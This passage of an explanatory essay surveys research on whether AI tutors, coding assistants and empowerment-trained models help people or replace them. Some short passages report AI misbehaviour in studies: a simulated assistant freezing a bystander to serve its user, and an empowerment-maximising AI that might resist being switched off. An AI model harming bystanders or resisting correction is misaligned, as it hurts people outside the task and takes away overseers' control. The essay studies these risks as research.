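*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run in March 2026 with more than 6,000 middle-school students in the district that includes Chattanooga, Tennessee. The researchers randomly gave some students an AI tutor that avoided giving direct answers, while the others used the same practice software without AI. They also randomly required some students to get three questions in a row right before moving on. Under this rule, a student gains little from extracting one answer from the tutor, because they still have to answer the next question.

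Students with the tutor worked more slowly and completed about one question fewer in the first exercise, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. A week later, among students who had practised under the three-in-a-row rule, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the material from that exercise. This gain was about as large as the effect of practising the material at all, but it was only marginally significant and could be due to chance. The rule without the tutor produced no clear gain. Nobody in the trial had an ordinary chatbot, so it can't show how much the tutor's guardrails contributed. It does suggest that a rule outside the conversation can influence what students get from the model.

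Other trials have found that gains during practice didn't carry over to the exam. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), students who got early access to an AI tutor for mathematical proofs did better on their homework but no better in their exams. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a 2026 study of online maths practice, describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people did better at maths and reading with AI help, but were then less persistent and less successful without it.

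But ordinary chat doesn't always harm learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of such trials, includes one with 187 dental students at Wuhan University. They spent a week learning operative skills from videos, with or without ChatGPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4. In a virtual-reality test without AI, the ChatGPT group scored 0.67 standard deviations higher, enough to lift an average student above roughly three-quarters of the other group. One possible reason is that a chatbot can do a whole maths exercise for a student but can only explain how to prepare a tooth.

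Recent models can also compete with human tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) compared the two on preparation for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, and found equivalent learning gains. Human tutors had the highest average gain in the verbal section, while several models outperformed them in the quantitative section. This helps students who could never afford a tutor, but may hurt tutors who make their living from GRE students. A default that makes the model teach properly protects the student's learning and may also make the tutor easier to replace.

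A tutoring company can set other defaults to keep its tutors involved. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial with 165 students at five British secondary schools, in which expert tutors supervised a Google model and could revise its messages. Under this arrangement, the tutor still decides what the student reads, but the company also learns how often its tutors change the messages, which it would want to know before deciding whether to keep paying them.

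OpenAI and Google have added similar guardrails to their ordinary chatbots. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes ChatGPT's Study Mode, which asks questions and gives hints instead of showing the full answer, and Gemini's Guided Learning, which explains a concept gradually and checks that the user has followed. The paper noted in October 2025 that nobody had systematically evaluated such modes in live classrooms. GPT Tutor is the most similar of the systems above, but it had a teacher's solution for every problem, which a general study mode lacks. Students who tire of Study Mode's hints can also switch back to ordinary chat.

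### Learning a new tool at work

Programmers can also finish a task without understanding it. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio and were told to work as fast as they could. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

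The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin report this as a gap of 17 per cent, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15. The group also wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that anyone who supervises code written by AI needs. People without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to find them. Tamkin works for Anthropic and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship, so commercial bias would more likely have favoured the assistant.

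Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the people with the assistant into six groups:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find errors or check the code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
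| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These 24 people averaged about 51 per cent, so a gap of 15 points implies that the group without an assistant averaged roughly 66. The 12 people in the last three rows, who used the assistant thoughtfully, averaged 69, while the other 12 averaged 33. If these figures are about right, the thoughtful users learned about as much as people who had no assistant, and the other 12 learned far less.

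The experiment doesn't show that an assistant should explain its code by default, because it randomly assigned only access to the assistant, and the users decided how to use it. The two people who asked follow-up questions may have been curious or skilled programmers who would have scored 86 per cent anyway. If so, forcing explanations on the four who only wanted code might achieve nothing, because they wouldn't read them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) sorts studies by this distinction between the conditions that researchers assign and the usage they only observe. Lehmann's *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) has the same limitation. According to Oreopoulos and colleagues' summary, students in his coding classes who asked a model for explanations tended to learn more and those who asked for solutions didn't, but the students had chosen what to ask for.

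The Turkish experiment is stronger evidence on this point because it assigned the default at random. It found a smaller difference than the table suggests. GPT Tutor only brought students back to the level of the textbook group.

### Labelling conversations

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, covers far more people than any experiment. It sorts conversations by how the user and the model divide the work. A conversation counts as *automation* if the user hands over a task with little further involvement, or only passes back results such as error messages until the task is done. It counts as *augmentation* if the user works on a draft with Claude over several turns, asks for an explanation, or has Claude check the user's own work.

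In the first report, from February 2025, augmentation led automation by 57 per cent to 43. In September 2025 Anthropic added data on businesses that connect their own software to Claude through a programming interface. About 77 per cent of that traffic was automation, compared with about half of the conversations in the chat app. In data from November 2025, augmentation led again in the chat app, by 52 per cent to 45.

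The figures can't separate the effect of a channel's defaults from what its users already wanted, because nobody assigned users to channels at random. Unlike a programming interface, a chat window prompts a person to reply, which might explain some of the contrast between the two channels. But a business that wants to process 10,000 invoices overnight will choose the programming interface so that no one has to reply.

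The labels also describe the form of a conversation, and its effect on the person may be quite different. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the two people who scored 86 per cent began by having the assistant write their code, which looks like automation. The four who scored 24 per cent included people who kept asking the assistant to check their work, which the Index would count as augmentation. It would also count as augmentation if someone spent 80 messages refining a letter to an estranged brother and then sent something he didn't mean. Sumner's port of Bun would count as automation, though for him it looked more like amplification.

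Measuring a model's effect on a person's agency requires knowing what they could do before, what they can do afterwards, and what would have happened without the model. A transcript rarely contains any of this. It also leaves out other people, such as a colleague who used to write the letters the model now writes. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* compares data from the Index with the education that different occupations require. It treats the result only as an association between groups of jobs, which can't show whether any particular worker became more or less skilled.

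### Ratings and regrets

A conversation can lead someone to do something they regret, such as sending a bad message, without weakening their skills. Sharma and colleagues tried to detect this directly in their study of Claude conversations. The distortions they looked for are failures in a particular situation, not a lasting loss of capacity.

The conversations came from a single week in December 2025, and about 60 per cent used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share with moderate or severe potential for such distortion still ranged from less than 1 per cent in software development to about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, so what people bring to the model seems to matter a great deal. A default that suits a programmer, such as answering directly and getting on with the task, may be a poor one for somebody who asks whether to leave her husband.

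The most common severe problem was potential distortion of the user's beliefs, in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Clear evidence that a user had acted against their own values was rarer, at 0.018 per cent. These cases included people who sent romantic messages Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". The true figure is probably higher, because a user who regrets a message may never return to the chat to mention it. But nobody knows how many of these people would have sent something equally regrettable without help.

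Users tended to rate potentially distorting conversations well. Ratings were far below average where users had visibly acted against their own values, consistent with the regret they often expressed, but above average where they had visibly adopted false beliefs. People notice when a message has ruined a relationship, but are much less likely to notice that they have come to believe a conspiracy theory. A company that adjusted its defaults to users' ratings might therefore correct the first problem while making the second worse. The ratings are a rough guide at best, because they come only from people who chose to leave them and each one applies to a whole conversation.

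Beacock and colleagues found that some users were warier of their own habits. Travis, an American who used a chatbot to improve his data analysis, said he had to stop himself from asking it to do a simple sum. "You're getting dumb," he told himself, and did it in his head. In effect, he set his own default for arithmetic and kept using the chatbot for the rest.

### More languages through an agent

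If handing over work always disempowered people, coding agents should be among the most disempowering products on sale. A chat assistant suggests code that the developer has to read, insert and run. Anthropic's Claude Code edits the files, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again, so it works with much more autonomy even when the underlying model is the same.

Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, over 28 months. They dated each developer's adoption of Claude Code from the first code change that listed Claude as a co-author, and compared early adopters with later ones. Before adoption, the developers used an average of 0.9 programming languages a month. In the month they adopted Claude Code, that number rose by 2.5, and it stayed significantly higher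 for months. About 1.2 of the added languages were ones they hadn't used earlier in the record. Narrow specialists took up two to three times as many new languages as equally active generalists.

Some of this increase could be Claude's own output, so Quispe and Xu repeated the analysis without the changes that listed Claude as a co-author. About two-thirds of the increase remained. This suggests that Claude's output doesn't explain most of the increase, although developers can use AI for a change without it being listed as a co-author.

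It's harder to rule out that the choice of a new language came first. A developer who has decided to write an application in Rust may install Claude Code because she doesn't know Rust. Quispe and Xu say their design can't exclude this, and they describe their results as associations. Even in that case, she chose the agent to do something she wanted to do and might otherwise have given up on. That sounds more like amplification than displacement, even though the agent was working at a level of autonomy where the developer writes little of the code.

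Quispe and Xu claim only that developers can produce working software in more languages, not that a Python specialist learns to write Rust unaided. In their model, delegated work is worth nothing to a developer who can't specify what she wants and check the result. Shen and Tamkin found the largest loss in the kind of skill that checking requires. An experienced developer acquired that skill over years of fixing her own mistakes, and it probably transfers fairly well to a new language. A beginner who delegates from the first day might never acquire it, and then the wider choice of languages would be worth much less to him. Neither study can show whether this happens, because Shen and Tamkin's lasted about an hour and Quispe and Xu's didn't test anybody's skills.

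The GitHub study also doesn't measure effects on people outside its data. If a Python specialist can now deliver the Rust part of a project, her team may not hire the Rust programmer it would once have needed. Whether the agent has replaced anyone depends, as with the port of Bun, on what the team would have done without it.

### Getting round a default

In Turkey, a teacher and another member of staff stayed in each classroom to make sure students didn't open other applications, so GPT Tutor's guardrails only had to work under supervision. At home, a student whose maths software withholds the answer can paste the problem into an ordinary chatbot.

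*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) looked for signs of this in millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform, covering eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. FutureEd's *From the Field*, which identifies the platform as ALEKS, reports that students' behaviour changed only on problems that are easy to hand to a chatbot. The change grew steadily over that period and disappeared when someone supervised the students. The researchers couldn't see what else was on the students' screens, and the paper hasn't yet been peer reviewed, so it doesn't prove that the students were using AI, though it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all three facts.

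Adults do the same, even when a researcher has told them not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did when the researchers tried again with stricter warnings. The researchers eventually recruited people through another platform, where they could record participants' screens.

The three-in-a-row rule in Tennessee is harder to get around than an instruction to give hints, but only if someone supervises the student, because an unsupervised student can copy three answers almost as easily as one.

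Employers can undo the effect of a default without changing the software. Shen and Tamkin told people to finish as fast as possible, as many managers do. The people who had the assistant write everything took 19.5 minutes, and the two who did the same but then asked questions about the code took 24. The groups were tiny and the exact difference means little, but a manager who counts finished tasks will reward people who delegate everything over those who stop to understand the code. An assistant that explains its code by default won't help much if nobody has time to read the explanations.

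An employer or a regulator can also push people to rely less on automation. American aviation authorities worried that pilots were losing their skills and recommended that they use the autopilot less. A software firm could similarly have its junior developers fix some errors without AI. The firm would have slower developers for a while, and some of the benefit would go to whichever firm employs them later.

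A default can make a difference to people who stay within it, as GPT Tutor did for those students, but it lasts only as long as someone has a reason to keep it. An upcoming exam may not be reason enough. The Turkish exams counted towards students' grades, but the students with GPT Base still asked it for the answers, apparently without noticing that they were learning less.

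## Can a model be trained to empower people rather than stand in for them?

People can often bypass a default in seconds, so some researchers have tried to build the difference between an assistant and a replacement into the model itself. To do this in post-training, they need a score that rises when a person becomes able to do more. A score for finished tasks won't work, because a model can finish a task by excluding the person. In 2005, the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that might work, which they called *empowerment*.

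### Counting the rooms a person can reach

Empowerment is the most information that a person's actions can carry about what happens next:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the current situation, A is what the person does (in the original version, a sequence of actions), and S′ is the situation they end up in. I is the *mutual information*, the number of bits by which learning A reduces an observer's uncertainty about S′. The distribution p(a) is how often the person takes each action, and the formula uses the distribution that makes I largest.

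If every action has one certain result, the formula comes down to counting:

E(s) = log₂ (number of states the person can reach)

Suppose a woman is in a corridor with eight doors, and only two of them open. She can reach two rooms, so her empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If someone unlocks the other six doors, it rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Her empowerment is lower when her actions have uncertain results. If she has two buttons for two doors, and each button opens the wrong door one time in ten, her empowerment is about 0.53 bits instead of 1. If the buttons open the doors at random, it is 0, although she still ends up in one of the two rooms.

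Now suppose a robot correctly guesses that she wants to be in the kitchen and carries her there. It has met her goal, but her empowerment is 0 while it carries her, because nothing she does affects where she ends up. A robot that unlocks the six doors and steps aside raises her empowerment to 3 bits without knowing where she wants to go.

Empowerment in this sense doesn't depend on who does the work, since giving an order is also an action, so it doesn't cleanly separate helping people from acting for them. If the woman can't walk, and the robot carries her to whichever of the eight rooms she names, she has 3 bits of empowerment although the robot does all the moving. That seems right, since people who delegate can keep their agency if they control the result. But it also means that software that replaces people can raise someone's empowerment. If an insurer's system settles every claim exactly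 as a manager instructs, the manager's choices determine more than they did when thirty clerks used their own judgement, and the clerks' choices no longer determine anything. Anyone using the formula to judge whether a system empowers people must first decide whose actions to put into it.

The formula also treats all states alike, so eight broom cupboards are worth as much as eight rooms.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier attempts to build assistants on this idea. Du and colleagues (2020) estimated a person's empowerment by simulating random actions. Myers and colleagues (2024) measured *effective empowerment*, which is easier to estimate because it is based on the mix of actions the person actually uses rather than the best possible mix. Such work mostly used simple grid worlds and video games.

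Effective empowerment uses a person's actual mix of actions instead of the best possible mix, and this changes what the measure rewards. A man who can enter any of eight rooms but always goes to the kitchen has 3 bits of empowerment. His effective empowerment is 0, because an observer who knows his habits learns nothing from seeing which room he enters.

### Stopping where the choice begins

Ellis and colleagues applied effective empowerment to language models that suggest code. Programmers often accept a large block of suggested code, then have to repair the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. The Empower method aims to prevent this by training the assistant to write whatever is obvious and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

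To find that point, they take a finished program, cut it at a random place, and use a language model to estimate the probability of the text that follows. Suppose the next five pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, each given everything before it. The running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92, 0.83 and 0.33. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first four pieces and leave the fifth to the programmer. The method doesn't require human ratings or a guess about what the programmer is trying to build.

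The link to empowerment is an inequality:

I(next word; future text) ≤ H(next word)

H measures how unpredictable the next word is. A predictable word carries little information, so it can't change much about what an observer expects later. If the assistant writes the predictable words, the programmer can spend more time on the others.

Unpredictability is only an upper limit, though, and it can be a poor guide to importance. A programmer's choice between naming a variable "total" or "result" may be hard to predict, but the program will run the same way. A clerk who approves 99 of every 100 claims is very predictable, but the insurer may employ her for the one she doesn't approve. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending their method to agents that automatically take the actions a person would predictably take. An agent trained this way might approve nearly all of the clerk's claims.

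The point where the obvious part ends also depends on how well the model that estimates the probabilities can predict the rest of the code. Ellis and colleagues deliberately showed it only the code so far, not the programming problem. With the problem included, it could probably have predicted much more of the solution, and the assistant would have learned to write more of it. A better predictor of human behaviour could also lead the assistant to write more and leave fewer decisions to the person, even if the objective stayed the same.

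The first test of Empower used a simulated programmer, Google's model Gemma-3-27B. It could accept or reject each suggestion and then write up to ten tokens (words or pieces of words) of its own, for at most 50 rounds per problem. The assistants were smaller models. Those trained with Empower were compared with untrained ones, with or without a limit on the length of their suggestions, and with ones that had learned to reproduce a fixed or random length of the programmer's text. On 554 competitive programming problems, Empower led to more correct programs than any of the alternatives. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, its success rate was more than twice that of the strongest alternative.

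Ellis and colleagues also scored how much effort a correct program took:

score = 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

A wrong program scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.999⁹⁰, or about 0.91, if the programmer read 400 tokens and wrote 100. Empower also scored highest on this measure, so its advantage didn't come from making the programmer do all the work.

But the programmer in this experiment was also a language model, so two models wrote the programs without human help. Training the assistant to be empowering made the pair more successful, which shows a gain in fully automated programming at least as directly as a gain for people.

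A second experiment had 18 human programmers work for 15 minutes with Empower and 15 minutes with an untrained model limited to 20 tokens, without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would enjoy using Empower more than the other model. The programmers accepted 8.1 per cent of Empower's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other model's, and they later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from Empower. Empower also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, and its suggestions were roughly half as long.

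People may simply prefer an assistant that says less, and a comparison with a rival whose suggestions were equally short and infrequent would have tested this. The human study also used a much lower threshold than the simulation, about 0.06 instead of 0.8, because people in a pilot had tended to prefer it. At that threshold, the assistant in the example above would also have written the fifth piece, which had only a 40 per cent chance of being what the programmer wanted. The published results cover preferences and edits, but not whether people solved more problems or what they could do afterwards without the assistant.

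### Somebody else in the building

An assistant that empowers its user can also take control away from someone nearby. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager, so that the rest of the team can't find anywhere to meet. The paper measures how often helping one person disempowers another in 400 simulated five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes.

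A user and a bystander walk towards goals in the grid, and when either reaches one, a new goal appears elsewhere. Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps, and others to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. Neither objective included the bystander. An assistant counted as disempowering if it left the bystander with less effective empowerment than an assistant acting at random did. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened.

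| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In the last two rows, assistants with the same powers treated the bystander very differently, depending on what they had learned to maximise. Yang and colleagues think the goal-serving assistant froze the bystander because their movements interfered with the user's progress. The empowerment-maximising assistant estimated the future by assuming the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze them. If they are right, a fairly small detail of the objective had a large effect.

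The objective mattered most when the assistant was most capable, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to separate the two kinds of AI in post-training. But even the better objective disempowered the bystander in more than a quarter of layouts. In one, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user's goals never appeared in that corner. An assistant that acts at random would sometimes free the bystander by accident, so part of what the study counts as disempowerment is a failure to help.

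Yang and colleagues also tried giving the bystander's empowerment equal weight with the user's in 106 layouts where the ordinary empowering assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and didn't change significantly in the others. The user reached significantly fewer goals.

The clerks in the claims office are bystanders in this sense. Their manager is the user, and an assistant may make the manager's choices more effective by making the clerks' choices irrelevant. An assistant that gave the clerks and the manager equal weight would have a reason to keep the clerks involved in decisions, but the manager would get less from it and probably wouldn't buy it. Yang and colleagues point out that there is no objectively correct set of weights. The bystanders in their simulations followed fixed rules, whereas real clerks can complain, join a union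 or resign.

### Power for everyone

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective that covers everybody the AI affects. Heitzig and Potham measure power by the goals people can attain, because Klyubin's measure doesn't mention goals. The AI considers a wide range of goals each person might have, without trying to work out which ones they actually have. It estimates how likely the person would be to attain each goal, given what they know, how they usually behave and what other people will do.

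A reworked version by Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives the form of the objective from a list of axioms. If C is a person's chance of attaining a particular goal, reduced if it would take a long time, then with the setting they recommend, that person's power is:

power = log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals)

Someone who can choose either of two certain outcomes has log₂ (1² + 1²) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, can get any of the four outcomes with probability ½, and has log₂ (4 × (½)²) = 0 bits. Klyubin's formula gives 1 bit in both cases, because the outcome still reveals which toss the person chose. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable control, so the AI has a reason to reduce uncertainty for people.

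The next step combines the power of different people. In its simplest form it is:

total = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−power) over all people)

Two people with 3 bits each give a total of 2. If one has 1 bit and the other 5, the total is only about 0.91, even though both pairs have 6 bits between them. Raising the stronger person from 5 bits to 10 increases the total to just under 1, and no further increase can take it past 1. Raising the weaker person from 1 bit to 2 instead increases it to 1.83. An AI with this objective would therefore gain very little by helping the manager at the clerks' expense.

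Heitzig and Potham expect the objective to encourage other useful behaviour. People can attain more goals if they understand the AI, so it has a reason to label its buttons properly and promise to respond to commands in predictable ways. They also expect it to follow orders, accept correction, and protect both people and itself from harm. Accepting correction could conflict with this protection, since an AI that is good at empowering people might calculate that they would lose power if they switched it off.

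So far this is a theory with simplified examples, and it needs a model of the world that can predict how people's prospects will change. Suppose AI does all the work and carries out everyone's wishes. At first, everyone has a great deal of power by this measure. If Brynjolfsson is right that the technology's owners could later stop sharing its benefits, people's long-term power is much lower, but the AI will account for that loss only if its model predicts it.

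An AI that succeeded at this would also be an extremely capable planner. Its developers could reuse nearly all of it for a different objective, including its model of the world, its model of human behaviour and its method of choosing actions. A company could give the same planner the objective of settling claims as cheaply as possible. Progress on such an AI would therefore have a large spillover even if its original objective worked exactly as intended.

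### Six habits of a chatbot

Developers can also train a model to show particular habits that support people's agency, without using a single formula for power. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models for six such habits. For each habit, one language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another read the replies and took points off for specific faults. For example, a reply to a student's question started with ten points and lost seven if it gave the final answer.

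| Habit | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out something essential | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a liking for palindromes, ahead of money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision for them | 39% |
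| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without being told the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the model to be a romantic partner or a professional adviser | 33% |

No developer's models did well on every measure. Anthropic's gave the most support overall and were the most likely to leave important decisions to the user, scoring 60 per cent on this compared with 18 per cent for xAI's. But they scored lowest for avoiding value manipulation, at 25 per cent compared with 56 per cent for Meta's, because they tended to steer users back towards conventional benefits such as money. xAI's models were the best at correcting misinformation.

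More capable models didn't consistently support people's agency better. Several of the newest models in the test scored between 62 and 81 per cent on asking clarifying questions, while 12 older models scored below 10. But on social boundaries, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent and its later Claude 4 models between 12 and 24. This is some of the best evidence that support for agency can change independently of general ability, although here support fell as the models improved. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently.

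Sturgeon and colleagues chose the six habits partly because they were practical to test, and don't want developers to treat the scores as targets, since an experienced user, for instance, may prefer a good guess to a clarifying question. They also had 468 people judge 900 of the replies. These people often disagreed with one another, and the model that did the scoring agreed with their average better than individual people did. The model's agreement with the average supports using it as the judge, but the disagreement among people suggests there may be no settled answer about which replies support agency.

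The six habits would probably differ in how much they also help companies replace people. A model that notices a false statement in a claim file is a better assistant to the clerk and also a better substitute for her. A model that respects a user's fondness for palindromes is probably also good at following an insurer's peculiar rules. Asking clarifying questions is useful whenever someone is available to answer, even if that person is a customer of a company that has dismissed its staff. But a company that wants to automate claims gains little from a model that holds back answers so that people learn, or declines to make their decisions for them. A funder who wanted to help assistants more than replacements could concentrate on these last two habits.

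A model with all six habits can still be good at replacing people. Anthropic's models had the best overall results, and a later Anthropic model did most of the work of porting Bun. The scores don't measure what happens to a third person whose work the model takes over, because every test consists of one user message and one reply. Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model shows the habits. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked clarifying questions unusually often for its time, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the message, even a request to act as a helpful assistant.

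### Knowledge without goals

Empower changes how much an assistant does before it stops. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical approach, a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions while honestly reporting its uncertainty. It would have no goals and would leave all action to someone else.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes something similar for existing language models. It treats a model's "agency" (the software's tendency to act, not a person's capacity) as a property that can be measured and controlled separately from intelligence. The paper proposes finding this property in the model's internal representations and adjusting it along three dimensions with "agency sliders".

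If knowledge and the tendency to act are separable, a developer could improve a model's knowledge while keeping its tendency to act low. The resulting model would be good at helping people but poor at replacing them in work that takes long planning. For example, if the model could only answer questions about Zig and Rust, somebody would still have had to organise the port of Bun.

In many other jobs, a system that takes no actions can still replace people. An insurer could ask a Scientist AI how likely each claim is to be valid, then use a few lines of ordinary software to pay every claim rated above 95 per cent and refuse the rest. The clerk would no longer make the decision, even though neither the AI nor the software has goals. More accurate predictions make this arrangement more attractive. Bengio's proposal is aimed mainly at a different danger, AI systems that pursue their own goals,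 and it could prevent that without preserving people's role in decisions.

Others can also add goals to a model built without them. Heitzig and Potham (2025) assume an agent that plans with a world model like the Scientist AI. Their agent is meant to empower people, but a planner with an objective that is worse for people could use the same knowledge.

### Visible steps, quick answers and steering

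In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (October 2026), the economist Unger and the computer scientist Narayanan argue that the whole AI field should work on different technical problems. They reject the idea that AI inherently leads to automation, though they don't oppose automation in general. They think computer scientists neglect collaboration between people and AI partly because of commercial incentives and partly because of their field's culture. The four research problems they set out include making an agent's steps visible, making the agent fast enough for conversation, and letting people steer it while it works.

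Developers usually judge an agent by its final result, which it may reach in ways a person can't follow. Unger and Narayanan want "white box" agents that show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work, so that people can step in. They think the main obstacle is a lack of data. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings, without the sketches and revisions behind them, may learn to produce a similar picture but can't guide a painter through the steps.

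Programming is an exception, because public code repositories record how software develops, change by change. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents had learned to produce only finished programs that no one could read. They think programmers would find such agents dystopian, because the agents would replace them instead of extending their abilities. They want similar records for law, medicine and the sciences.

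But the same records also help to automate the work, as Unger and Narayanan observe. They describe a "quiet gold rush" in which Meta and specialised companies such as Mercor capture how people do their jobs. Meta, they say, studies its own employees in order to replace them. A record of a lawyer's drafts, doubts and corrections can teach a model to explain its reasoning to lawyers or to do the work without them. The past chats that trained the support workers' assistant were a record of this kind.

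Programming suggests that the spillover is large. It has the richest public records of any profession, and it is also where agents have taken over some of the longest pieces of work. The records still help programmers keep control. Sumner could correct the agents during the port of Bun because he could read their code and didn't have to rely on test results alone. Visible steps may therefore preserve people's ability to intervene even if companies need fewer people.

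The second problem Unger and Narayanan identify is speed. If a colleague left the room for 20 minutes to think about every question, the two of you could delegate work to each other but could hardly hold a conversation. People now choose between quick but superficial chatbots and thorough but slow agents. Many programmers report that supervising coding agents has left them overloaded and without the absorbed state, known as flow, that they used to enjoy. Unger and Narayanan hypothesize that faster agents could restore flow.

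Faster responses help assistants more than they help systems that work unattended. A company that processes 10,000 invoices overnight doesn't much care whether each one takes two seconds or two minutes, but an accountant discussing an invoice with the model does. This difference disappears in customer support, because a customer waiting for a reply needs speed just as much when no human worker is involved.

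Continual steering is the most promising of the three for separability. Today a person typically gives an agent a task, walks away and comes back to check the result. In Unger and Narayanan's alternative, the person takes part throughout and can redirect the agent at any moment. An agent that works alone has no use for being steered, so better ways of steering would directly improve only agents that work with people. Steering can still help automation later, because each correction records how a person works. If the developer trains on those corrections, the next model may need fewer of them.

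### Scoring a model with people and without them

A developer could check for spillover before releasing a model by testing it both with people and alone. Suppose a new training method raises the success rate of people using the model from 40 to 60 per cent, and the model's success rate alone from 30 to 32 per cent. People gain 20 points and the model alone gains 2, so the spillover is 2 ÷ 20, or 10 per cent. If the model's solo rate had risen to 48 per cent instead, the spillover would be 90 per cent, and the method would be nearly as useful for replacing people as for helping them. A funder could require both scores and favour methods with low spillover.

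None of the experiments above measured both. Ellis and colleagues compared success rates only for a simulated programmer, and the people in Yang and colleagues' grids were also simulated. Researchers like simulated people because they are cheap and don't get tired. But if a model can stand in for a person well enough to test an assistant, a company could also use that model in place of the person, so researchers who test this way have already assumed part of what they should be measuring.

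To measure the solo score, an evaluator would also have to use the best harness available, because the harness matters as much as it did for Astra. Even then, the test could only establish how well the model works alone at present. For a model trained with Empower, an obvious harness to try is a loop that prompts it for another suggestion each time it stops.

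## Do systems built to assist people turn into systems that replace them?

A programmer could write such a loop in an afternoon, and it would make Empower continue past the choices it had learned to leave to people. Coding assistants have moved in the same direction because the companies that sell them wanted them to. If assistants in other fields follow, the two kinds of AI might be easy to tell apart at release but still fail the test of durability.

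### From the next line to the whole program

When GitHub released a preview of Copilot in 2021, it suggested the next line or so of code, and the programmer pressed a key to accept it. From late 2022, ChatGPT could write a whole function on request, but the programmer still had to insert and run it. By 2025, agents such as Claude Code also inserted and ran the code. In May of that year, GitHub added an agent to Copilot that works on a task in the background and returns a finished set of changes for someone to approve.

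In about four years, the programmer went from operator to approver on the scale that Feng and colleagues proposed. But programmers can still use the earlier product, accepting suggestions a line at a time in the same editor. The companies built the substitute on the same foundations as the assistant and sold it to the same customers.

The research organisation METR has tracked the *time horizon* of such systems, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. By May 2026 it warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks.

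A model fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, so a long horizon doesn't mean that an employer can replace the programmer. Somebody has to notice the failures, and whether it is worth paying a person to do that depends on how much the failures cost.

### Advice and action

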